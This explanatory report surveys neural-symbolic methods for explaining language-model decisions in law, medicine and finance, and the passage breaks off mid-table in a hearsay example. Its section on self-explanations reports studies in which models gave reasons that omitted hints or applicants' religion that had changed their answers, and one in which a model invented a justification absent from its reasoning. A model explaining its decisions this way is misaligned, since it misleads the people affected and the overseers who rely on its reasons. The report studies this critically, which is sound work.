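# Neural-Symbolic Integration for Explaining Language Model Decisions in Law, Medicine, Finance and Other Specialised Fields

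## What it means to explain a language model's decision with rules

Neural-symbolic integration combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit rules that a computer applies by fixed logic. Work on it goes back to the 1990s, and large language models have given it a new purpose. A large language model can read a contract, a clinical note or a benefits file and return a verdict with fluent reasons within seconds, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. In a neural-symbolic system, explicit rules determine part of the decision, so the system can show which facts it used and which rules led from them to the result. This matters most where someone could lose money, health or liberty because of a decision, and in several of those fields the law requires reasons.

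### What the model does and what the rules do

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network is good at guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of writing, and further training teaches it to answer questions. When a caseworker gives it a letter and asks whether the sender qualifies, the network turns the words into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The knowledge that shapes the answer is spread across the weights, so there is no single place where a lawyer could inspect an eligibility rule. But the network can usually handle misspellings, odd phrasing and circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

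A symbolic layer is the part of a system that holds explicit rules and applies them by fixed logic. For example, the first rule of the British Nationality Act 1981, slightly simplified, makes a child a British citizen if the child was born in the United Kingdom, the birth took place after the Act came into force in 1983, and at least one parent was a British citizen or settled in the country when the child was born. A logic program states this as a conclusion with three conditions. Given facts about a particular child, the program checks whether they satisfy every condition. If they do, it outputs the conclusion with a proof trace, which records the chain of facts and rules that led to it. The program always gives the same answer for the same facts.

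A symbolic layer often includes two other tools, an ontology and a solver. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the things in a field, their properties and the relations between them. It might state that every mother is a parent, which lets a program called a reasoner infer that a rule about parents also covers mothers. A solver decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. An SMT solver such as Z3 also handles arithmetic, which rules about dates and income limits need. To test whether a conclusion follows from the facts and rules, a programmer adds a statement that the conclusion is false. If the solver shows that the statements cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows.

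Early systems showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from 1977, could display the rules that had led to a diagnosis. In law, a group at Imperial College wrote the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) recounts the heavy criticism that this achievement also drew. One objection was that legal language has an "open texture": its terms are vague and depend on context, so fixed rules cannot fully capture them. For example, whether a person is "settled" depends partly on whether they are "ordinarily resident" in the country, and no list of conditions can decide that in every case. Critics also complained that the group had consulted too few domain experts. This was part of a wider difficulty known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, which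 arises because experts must supply the rules by hand, often in a notation they do not know.

These programs also could not read a letter, so someone had to enter the facts in the right form. Language models can now do that.

### Why the model's own reasons are not enough

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Judging that explanation requires distinguishing accuracy from faithfulness. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the correct answer. Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. A model can give persuasive reasons that played no part in its diagnosis, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

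When a user asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a separate computation, a further pass through the network with the answer as part of its input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this second computation uses whatever produced the answer. It may produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Reasoning models are somewhat better in this respect because they write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the written steps can influence the result, though they can still leave things out.

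Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. Twelve open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without authorisation. Among the answers that a hint changed, the share whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. These figures depend on how the responses are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

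The final answer, which is all that most users see, discloses less than the thinking text. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for keywords in 10,506 cases where the models had followed a misleading hint. The final answer left out the hint in 67% of cases. Many of those answers were a single letter with no reasons, so they lacked an explanation rather than giving a false one. Others were worse, such as DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about diabetic patients and catheters. Its thinking text supported a different option from the hinted one, but the final answer justified the hinted option with a mechanism about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking text.

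Results from specialised fields are similar. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a hint naming a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. In a second test, the researchers blanked out the parts of each question that a model's reasoning had cited, one at a time. Only about a tenth of these removals changed the answer. This suggests that the cited parts often had little effect on the answer, although removing them one at a time misses parts that matter only in combination.

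Planted hints are artificial, and loan applications are closer to the decisions this report covers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of applications that differed in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the approval treated the same ratio as minor. The method reports only factors that responses rarely mention, so this case illustrates how an explanation can omit a factor that changed the decision, but it doesn't give an overall rate for such omissions.

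Newer models have the problem too. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), the framing of a report reversed half to four-fifths of selected decisions by four models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, yet only 20% to 68% of the rationales mentioned the framing. The paper also found the opposite error in Sonnet 4.6, which cited an increased probability in over 90% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not.

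Other work is more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. Only about 7% of explanations from frontier models misled every predictor in the test, compared with about 15% for small models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits to an input that would change their own prediction, and found that the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In Young's tests of whether models disclose hints, however, training method and model family mattered more than size. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to hint tests themselves, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one of its examples, the hint leads the model to reinterpret an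 "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, and the model then reasons from that reading to the hinted answer.

That last objection is right that the distorted steps may have produced the answer. But a reader who sees only those steps cannot tell that something outside the argument distorted them, and a person appealing against a refusal needs to know that. The 7% figure raises a similar problem. An engineer looking for general patterns can tolerate it, but a loan applicant cannot tell whether the explanation they received is one of the misleading ones.

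### Three ways to bring in rules

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, is the largest recent survey of the alternatives. It covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025, selected from about 50,000 records, and sorts them by the point at which they introduce rules.

In 79 of the studies, researchers extract rules from a network after training. They leave the network unchanged and train a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The surrogate may be a rule list or a decision tree, with rules such as "if the patient is over 60 and smokes, the risk is high". The main advantage of this method is that an organisation can apply it to a system already in use. Its weakness is that a short rule list misses unusual cases, while a list long enough to cover them is unreadable.

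Another 71 studies inject rules during training. Suppose doctors want a network to treat every patient who is both pregnant and diabetic as high-risk. The usual method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{sym}}(\theta; C)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, the first term measures ordinary prediction errors, the second measures violations of the rules C, and λ sets how heavily violations count. A larger λ makes the network follow the rules more closely, but it can lower accuracy if the rules are incomplete or wrong. Although the penalty makes violations rarer, only hard constraints in the network's architecture can rule them out. Injection therefore often explains an output only by stating that it satisfies certain rules, without describing how the network produced it.

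The remaining 123 studies build hybrid systems, in which symbolic reasoning is part of the decision from the start. In the simplest design, a network turns raw input into symbols and a rule engine applies rules to them. Other hybrids call a solver as a subroutine or build softened versions of logical rules into the network itself. Because the rules help to produce the result, their trace records something that happened in the system, whereas a surrogate can only imitate the system from outside. The number of hybrid studies rose from 46 in 2020–2022 to 69 in the period from 2023 to mid-2025. Over the same periods, injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and extraction studies fell from 37 to 35.

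The counts cover deep learning in general, including vision and robotics, so they are a poor guide to how common each design is among language models. The review's observation that studies with human subjects are scarce applies better to language models. Researchers mostly assume that a rule explains a decision because a person could read the rule. Stan and colleagues cite a 2021 set of experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 participants, that gives reason to doubt this assumption. People who saw a transparent model were less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

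### Fidelity, and how little it guarantees

A surrogate is only as good as its imitation, and the standard measure of that is fidelity: the share of cases in which an explanation, run as a predictor, gives the same output as the model it explains. For n test cases x₁ to xₙ, with f the model and s the surrogate,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. The correct answers appear nowhere in the formula. Fidelity compares the surrogate with the model, and accuracy compares either of them with the truth.

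A surrogate's accuracy can differ substantially from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the model. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 88, so that fidelity is 88%. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right in each of the 12 cases where they disagree. If the model is right in all 12, the surrogate is right on only 78 cases, far fewer than the model. If the 12 include all 10 of the model's errors, the surrogate corrects those and gets only the other two wrong, so it is right on 90 + 10 − 2 = 98, clearly more than the model. Anyone who plans to use the extracted rules for actual decisions therefore has to measure their accuracy separately.

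High fidelity does not establish faithfulness either. A lending model might react to postcodes while its surrogate's rules use only income. If income and postcode are correlated in the test data, the two will agree on almost every case, but the explanation will still give the wrong cause. They will disagree when a well-paid applicant comes from a poor district. To test for faithfulness, one has to intervene by changing the factor given in the explanation and checking whether the decision changes. Fidelity is also separate from accuracy, and the two can differ on contracts.

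### Do readable decisions cost accuracy?

Many people in the field have assumed that a model must give up some accuracy to be readable. This was a natural assumption, because accuracy rose and readability fell as machine learning moved from rules to neural networks and other complex models in the 1990s and 2000s. Stan and colleagues still find tasks where the most readable models do slightly worse than opaque ones. They suggest that in a high-stakes setting, many people would accept a loss of perhaps 1% or 2% in performance for a model they can audit.

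The best-known objection came from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who called the trade-off a myth in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and prior convictions. She argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data once someone has prepared it properly, and that a readable model makes errors in the data easier to find, which can improve accuracy. She also argued that a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while an imperfect one is wrong about the model in some cases and the user does not know which. For high-stakes decisions, she advised using an interpretable model from the start.

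It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the hard part is turning a document such as a tenancy agreement or a discharge letter into a table. A small set of rules cannot replace a language model for reading, but a hybrid can restrict the model to filling in the table and leave the decision to rules. The decision is then based on tabular data, where Rudin's argument is strongest. Whether accuracy suffers depends on how well the model fills in the table and whether the rules cover the cases that arise, so it has to be measured for each task.

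### Four tiers of explanation

Explanations of this kind differ in depth. Splitting an explanation into four tiers makes cases easier to compare, though the tiers are this report's own and not an established scheme. Suppose a father writes: "My daughter was born in Leeds in March 1994. I have lived here with indefinite leave to remain since 1991."

| Tier | What it supplies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
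| Evidence | The words relied on | "indefinite leave to remain since 1991" |
| Facts | What the words were taken to mean | A parent was settled in the UK at the time of the birth |
| Rules | How the facts gave the decision | UK birth, after the Act took effect, with a settled parent: citizen |
| Wording | The plain-language account | "Your daughter is British because you were settled here when she was born in Leeds." |

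A system may supply all four tiers or only some of them, and their quality can vary. A logic program gives a strong rules tier but, on its own, no evidence tier, because it does not process the letter. A surrogate also gives rules, but they describe an imitation of the system. The wording tier needs separate attention when a language model writes it, because the model can add a reason that is not in the trace or omit one that is. The citizen then receives an unsound explanation of a sound decision.

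Mistakes in the facts tier carry into the tiers above it. The citizenship rule needs three facts. If a model reads each one correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. For a rule with ten conditions, it would be about 60%. Real errors are rarely independent, since a badly scanned page can spoil several facts at once, but whatever the pattern of errors, the share of cases with all three facts right lies between 85% and 95%. The 86% is the share of cases in which every fact behind the decision is true. It differs from the accuracy of the decisions, because some decisions are correct even when some of the facts are wrong. For example, a child born in Paris fails this rule whether or not the program has the father's status right. In the other 14% of cases, the rules still run correctly and produce a trace that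 looks the same as one based on true facts.

### What a proof trace leaves unexplained

A proof trace starts from facts and shows, for example, how "a parent was settled" combined with two other facts to give "citizen". It does not show why the model took a sentence in a letter to mean that a parent was settled, and this is the central limit of the approach. The evidence tier helps because it includes a quotation, so a checker can see which passage to look at. But if the model picked the quotation, the quotation is another self-explanation, and the model's reading may have been caused by something elsewhere in the text.

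Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an odd example of such a cause. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, had to explain a short piece of code containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 runs, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which does not change the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs. The model had apparently relied on what the names suggested. A rule engine that received the wrong range as a fact would have applied its rules to it correctly, and its trace would not have shown the influence of the names.

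Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or labelled features help explain its behaviour. They gave the tools' output to a second model, which had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the first model did. None of the tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The test excluded methods that alter the network's internals as it runs, so those may still help. For now, editing the text, running the model again many times and counting the results is the dependable way to learn what drove a reading, and it is how the parameter names were exposed. The researchers estimate that each investigation costs one or two dollars, which is cheap for an appeal but adds up over every file in a benefits office.

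A symbolic layer shrinks the part of the decision that nobody can explain. It replaces one opaque step, from the whole letter to the verdict, with smaller opaque steps that each answer a narrow question. A caseworker can often check these answers against the page, for example by looking for a mention of indefinite leave to remain in the father's letter. Answers that involve vague terms are harder to check. Two careful people may read the same file and disagree about whether someone was "ordinarily resident". If the model reports that they were, that entry in the facts tier contains most of the legal judgment, and no rule explains how the model reached it.

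## Text classification: learning rules over human-readable concepts

Text classification means sorting documents into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. In the citizenship example, Parliament had already written the rule, but most classification tasks come with only thousands of documents that people have sorted. A system therefore has to learn the rules from those examples as well as read the facts.

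*From Semantics to Symbols*, a 2025 workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, introduced CogN-Syn, a system of this kind that is trained in two stages. The first stage trains a concept encoder, a network that maps a text to a fixed vocabulary of human-readable concepts. The second uses a differentiable logic layer to learn logical rules that use few of those concepts. The abstract reports that CogN-Syn performs competitively with black-box models, though it gives no figures, and that its three-tiered explanation helps to diagnose failures.

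### How a logic layer learns

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Software calculates how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. An ordinary logical rule gives the software nothing to work with, because its output is either true or false and a slight change to the rule usually leaves that output as it was. Soft logic gets round this by allowing any truth value between 0 and 1. Yang (2025), in *CLMN*, gives a common set of definitions:

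$$a \text{ AND } b = ab \qquad a \text{ OR } b = a + b - ab \qquad \text{NOT } a = 1 - a$$

When the values are exactly 0 or 1, soft AND and soft OR give the same results as ordinary logic. Suppose a housing charity wants to flag urgent letters, and the encoder scores one letter 0.9 for "mentions eviction" and 0.8 for "mentions a child". Soft AND gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the letter also scores 0.3 for "medical emergency", the rule "(eviction AND child) OR medical emergency" gives 0.72 + 0.3 − (0.72 × 0.3), or about 0.80.

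The layer also has to learn which concepts belong in the rule. One way is to give each concept score c an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\text{output} = \prod_i \bigl(1 - w_i(1 - c_i)\bigr)$$

A concept with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, which has no effect, while a concept with weight 1 contributes its own score, as in soft AND. Suppose a letter's scores are 0.9 for eviction, 0.8 for child and 0.1 for "asks for a phone call", and every weight starts at 0.5. The output is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.55, or about 0.47. Staff marked this letter urgent, so the output should be closer to 1. A small cut in the phone-call weight would raise the output about seven times as much as the same cut in the child weight and about fifteen times as much as one in the eviction weight, so training mostly lowers the phone-call weight. Routine letters that mention eviction but no child raise the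 child weight during training, because a higher child weight lowers their output. After many letters the weights may settle near 1, 1 and 0, and a programmer can round them and read off the rule "urgent if the letter mentions eviction and a child". A penalty on the sum of the weights keeps the rule short.

The rounded rule only approximates the calculation that produced the decision. If a rule joins ten conditions that each score 0.9, a reader would count all ten as met. But soft AND multiplies the scores to give 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so a system with a cut-off of 0.5 would answer no. The mismatch is smaller for short rules. An engineer can avoid it by using the rounded rule to make the decisions, but then has to measure its accuracy again.

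Logic layers can find the right rule when one exists. *LogicCBMs* (2025) trained a logic layer on synthetic data whose rules the researchers had chosen, including exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The learned rules matched the originals. This check is impossible with real letters or reviews, because nobody knows the correct rule.

### Misread concepts and bad rules

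A system with CogN-Syn's two stages can display the concept scores, the rule it applied to them and the resulting category, which helps staff trace an error. Suppose the charity's system marks an urgent letter as routine. If the letter says "he's changing the locks on Friday" and the eviction score is 0.2, the encoder has scored it wrongly. This is a mistake in the facts tier, and more training examples with such phrases should help. If the scores are right but the rule also requires a mention of a court, the mistake is in the rules tier and someone can edit the rule.

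The vocabulary may also have no concept for what makes the letter urgent, for example that the writer depends on an oxygen machine and the landlord is about to cut off the electricity. Every score is then correct, but no rule over the existing concepts can separate this letter from a routine one.

### What the concept step costs in accuracy

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, then uses them to predict the answer. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built one for text, called CB-LLM, in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each category, for a total of 208 to 476 per dataset. A second model, which compares the meanings of sentences by representing them as numbers, scores how closely each training text matches each concept. The researchers then train a language model to reproduce those scores and add a sparse linear layer, which multiplies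 each concept score by a weight and sums the results. The explanation is therefore a weighted list of concepts, not a logical rule.

The comparison is with RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on the same tasks without concepts. CB-LLM was also built on RoBERTa.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | CB-LLM | CB-LLM without label correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
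| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 94.5% | 90.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.3% |

Readable concepts seem to reduce accuracy very little in the middle column, but the last column qualifies that result. Most of the recovered accuracy comes from putting information about the answer into the concepts. Before training, a correction step looks up the right category of each training text and sets to zero the score of every concept that ChatGPT had proposed for another category. If a customer loved a restaurant but thought it overpriced, the correction records "overpriced" as absent, because that concept belongs to the negative category. The "overpriced" neuron therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review".

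An experiment by Sun and colleagues fits this reading. When they switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the classification of 2,726 Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews clearly expressed that something was overpriced. It may have misjudged some of the other 564, but the neuron may also have been responding to general displeasure.

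The loss in performance also depends on the task. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attached small concept modules to several layers of a language model, so that the final prediction uses only their output. On AG News, which has four distinct topics, accuracy was 94.4%, against 94.8% for the ordinary model. On toxic comments, the F1 score was 0.708 against 0.716; F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of relevant items the model finds. On a set of 28 overlapping emotions, the average F1 score fell from 0.523 to 0.459, with the largest drops on rare emotions. Training the model on the task first, then freezing it and fitting the concept modules, raised the score to 0.509.

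Ranjbar and colleagues also tested whether the prediction depends on these concepts. On the emotion task, removing the ten most supportive dimensions lowered the probability of the selected label by 0.28 on average, while removing randomly chosen ones lowered it by 0.001. The prediction clearly depends on the supportive dimensions, but the test does not show that their names are right, because language models proposed the names after training, based on sample texts.

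### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose the encoder gives two letters scores of 0.93 and 0.97 for "mentions eviction". A reader would take both as a yes. But a network trained to get the final answer right can use the difference between the scores to encode something else, such as how desperate the writer sounds, and the next stage can learn to decode it.

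Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects a wrong grade, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.

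The standard definition uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition for a concept that leaks information about the answer as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where Y is the answer, Cᵢ is the true value of a concept and Ĉᵢ is the model's version of it. A model's reading of "mentions eviction" should be no more informative about urgency than the fact itself. Scores can also leak information about one another.

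Yang's results include a case of leakage in text classification, although the paper does not present it as leakage. CLMN rates restaurant reviews using concepts such as food, service and noise, with a layer of soft rules over them. With BERT, an older language model, as its base, it labelled 85.9% of the concepts correctly, and its rules alone gave the right rating 65.4% of the time. Yang then removed the part of training that teaches the concepts and kept the part that teaches the rules. Concept accuracy fell to 26.5%, which means the scores had largely stopped tracking the concepts they were named after, but the accuracy of the rules rose slightly, to 67.3%.

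Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes. Training may put too little weight on getting the concepts right, the scores may have room for more detail than a yes or no needs, or the vocabulary may lack a relevant concept, as with the oxygen machine. When they removed concepts from the vocabulary, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons where the final stage was too simple for the true relationship, for instance a weighted sum where the answer depended on combinations of concepts. A logic layer can help with that last cause because it can represent combinations explicitly.

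*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. It tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the second predicts the answer better, the scores contain information that the labels don't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the example or its answer, so any accuracy above chance must come from elsewhere. In the paper's image tests, a model with software-generated concept labels leaked strongly because its final layer used the decimals in the scores to identify the category. CB-LLM also uses software-generated concept labels and passes decimals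 to its final layer, so it needs the same test on text.

However, a low leakage score does not show that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. CLMN's final output similarly bypasses its rules, combining the concepts with BERT's full representation of the text. That output was right on 69.3% of the reviews, compared with 69.5% for BERT alone. When the rules have to make the decision alone, accuracy is about four percentage points lower.

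### Remedies and their price

The most reliable remedy for leakage is to pass on only yes or no for each concept, and to train the encoder and the rules separately on correct labels. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in models of this type. Separate training does not reward the encoder for adding information about the final answer, and yes-or-no values have no decimals that could carry it. CogN-Syn already has separate stages, so it would only need to round its concept scores before the rules use them. This remedy lowers accuracy, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the loss as significant. That paper proposes replacing the list of concepts with a written caption of an image and training a separate text classifier on the captions. A caption can mention things that no fixed list anticipated, but the classifier is another neural network and has no readable rules.

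*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) introduced Deep Concept Reasoner, in which a neural network uses a detailed internal representation of each concept to construct a rule for the case at hand. The model then evaluates the rule using only the concepts' truth values. The reader can check that the rule gives the stated result, but cannot see why the network chose that rule.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that restricting the final stage to the concepts can badly damage performance, so some leakage may be worth having. This is reasonable for sorting news articles but harder to accept for a refusal that someone may appeal, because the person cannot see or answer the leaked part of the reason. Adding the missing concept to the vocabulary is slower, but it lets readers see the extra information.

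### Extracting rules from a trained network

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extract a surrogate rule set from a finished network. Their method starts by choosing a layer and looking for neurons that respond to one category more than the others. For each neuron it finds the threshold t that best separates the two groups, using a purity score:

$$\text{purity}(t) = \text{share of the category at or above } t + \text{share of all other inputs below } t$$

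A perfect neuron scores 2. A neuron that exceeds its threshold on 90% of sad tweets and stays below it on 85% of the rest scores 1.75. The method keeps the highest-scoring neurons for each category, 15 in the main text experiment, and treats each as an on/off condition.

Next, it records which conditions are on and off for every example in a category. It turns each distinct pattern into a clause by joining the conditions with AND, then joins the clauses with OR to form one long rule. A decision-tree program reduces this rule to the conditions that matter most. The resulting rules refer to numbered neurons, so the last step links them to words by masking one word at a time and checking whether a condition switches off. For example, masking "laughter", "smiling" or "playful" switched off neuron 344 in the last layer, which is associated with tweets labelled as joyful. However, each combination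 of a word and its position in the sentence had this effect in only one or two tweets.

Geng and colleagues applied this to DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, on roughly 5,000 tweets labelled as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. The network classified 80.59% of test tweets correctly, and the rules from its last layer classified 80.58% correctly. For the tweets, the paper doesn't report fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network. They could agree on anything from about 61% of the tweets to almost all of them, depending on how far their errors overlap.

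Rules from the last layer unexpectedly had fewer clauses than those from the third layer (114 compared with 280), and they were right 80.6% of the time rather than 62.8%. The shorter set is more accurate because most of the interpretation happens before the last layer, where the neurons nearly correspond to the four emotions. This also means that those rules explain less of how the network gets from words to emotion. When the researchers expressed the rules as words with positions in the sentence, such as "sad" near the end, the F1 score for sadness was 0.499, well above the 0.297 of a standard emotion dictionary. Even so, the rules don't fully explain how the network recognises sadness.

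Geng and colleagues report fidelity for small networks on four numerical datasets: one artificial, two on breast cancer and one on telescope signals. They compared their method with C5.0, a program that learns decision trees, and two earlier extraction methods, ECLAIRE and CGXplain. Each cell gives the average number of clauses, then fidelity.

| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NeuroLogic |
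|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 1; 53.0% | 87.0; 91.4% | 3.6; 92.4% | 10.8; 90.3% |
| MB-ER (receptor status) | 21.8; 89.3% | 48.3; 94.7% | 5.9; 94.7% | 5.8; 92.7% |
| MB-HIST (tumour type) | 12.8; 89.3% | 30.0; 89.4% | 5.2; 89.1% | 3.6; 92.0% |
| MAGIC (telescope) | 57.8; 85.4% | 392.2; 87.4% | 7.4; 91.5% | 6.0; 90.8% |

Shorter rule sets did not generally have lower fidelity. On the telescope data, CGXplain used about 7 clauses where ECLAIRE used 392, yet it agreed with the network more often, so much of the longer list was evidently redundant. Fidelity fell sharply only on the artificial data, where C5.0 produced a single clause. The correct rule there is an exclusive-or of two inputs, which needs two clauses, one for each way of being true. These results compare different methods, and pruning one rule set step by step could show a different relationship between length and fidelity.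 The tumour-type row also needs caution because only 8.7% of those patients have the rarer type. A rule that always named the common type would be right about 91% of the time, slightly more often than any of the four methods.

### Rules inside the decision and rules beside it

Extraction can still reveal problems in the training data. The words "musically", "live" and "ly" each activated DistilBERT's neurons for joy in 27 tweets, probably because the data contained a batch of near-identical posts promoting the app Musical.ly. An engineer who sees this can clean the data and retrain the network, but deleting the clause containing these words from the extracted rules would not change the network.

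If a system decides by applying its rules, deleting a clause changes how it classifies the next letter. The person affected can also contest the reason for a decision. Someone whose letter the charity marked as routine can point to the sentence about the locks and show that it does mention eviction. Correcting that one concept will change the outcome, provided that the concept's score encodes no other information and nothing bypasses the rule. Correcting an extracted rule would not change the outcome, even at 95% fidelity, because the network does not use that rule to make decisions.

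## Hearsay and clinical trial eligibility: applying written rules to facts a model extracts

Unlike the housing charity, which had to learn its rules from letters that staff had already sorted, courts and clinical trials have written rules, so a system only has to find the facts and apply the rules to them. American courts, for example, generally exclude hearsay. The Federal Rules of Evidence define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what the statement asserts is true. If a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and a lawyer uses this to prove that Tom was in town, it is hearsay. A remark is not hearsay if a lawyer uses it for a purpose that doesn't depend on its being true. For example, if Arthur told Bill in English that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, a lawyer can use the remark to prove that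 Arthur knew English.

*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) proposed a method for such rules called structured decomposition. An expert first defines the kinds of entity to look for, the properties they can have and the rule that combines them. A language model then picks out the entities in the text. In a second step, it decides which properties hold and writes a justification for each. In a third step, a conventional program, which was a solver in the 2025 version, applies the rule. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, January 2026) replaced the solver with an ontology and a reasoner, and added two more tasks, one from science and one from medicine.

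### The rule in OWL and SWRL

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard notation for ontologies. It describes a field using classes (kinds of thing) and properties (links between things). The hearsay ontology has three classes: Statement, OutOfCourtStatement and Hearsay. The last two are subclasses of Statement, so the reasoner infers that anything in them is also a Statement. The property hasAssertion links a statement to the claim it makes, and introducedForLegalIssue links it to the disputed issue. A third property, provesTruthOfAssertion, records that the party relies on the claim being true.

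SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, adds if-then rules to this vocabulary. The hearsay rule has five conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{Statement}(s) \land \text{OutOfCourtStatement}(s) \land \text{hasAssertion}(s,a) \\
&\land\ \text{introducedForLegalIssue}(s,l) \land \text{provesTruthOfAssertion}(s,l) \rightarrow \text{Hearsay}(s)
\end{aligned}$$

Here s is the statement, a is the claim and l is the legal issue. If every condition on the left holds, the reasoner adds s to the class Hearsay.

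Each class and property also has a plain-language description, which goes into the prompt so that the model never has to read this notation. The description of an out-of-court statement, for instance, includes cues to look for, such as "told his brother" as opposed to "testified in court". A lawyer can reword a description without changing the program.

OWL reasoners treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false, a convention called the open-world assumption. If the model fails to record that a remark was made out of court, the reasoner treats that fact as unknown and cannot classify the remark as Hearsay, so the system outputs "not hearsay". The verdict is therefore the same whether the model missed the fact or determined that it was false.

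### From a nod to a verdict

One test item concerns whether Martin punched James. The evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had. Sadowski and Chudziak show what a model extracted from this sentence. It identified the legal issue, the statement (the smile and nod) and the claim that the statement conveys (that Martin punched James). It then found that all five conditions hold:

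| Condition | The model's justification, shortened |
|---|---|
| It is a statement | The smile and nod were an intentional response to a direct question |
| Made out of court | It happened at the scene, with an officer |
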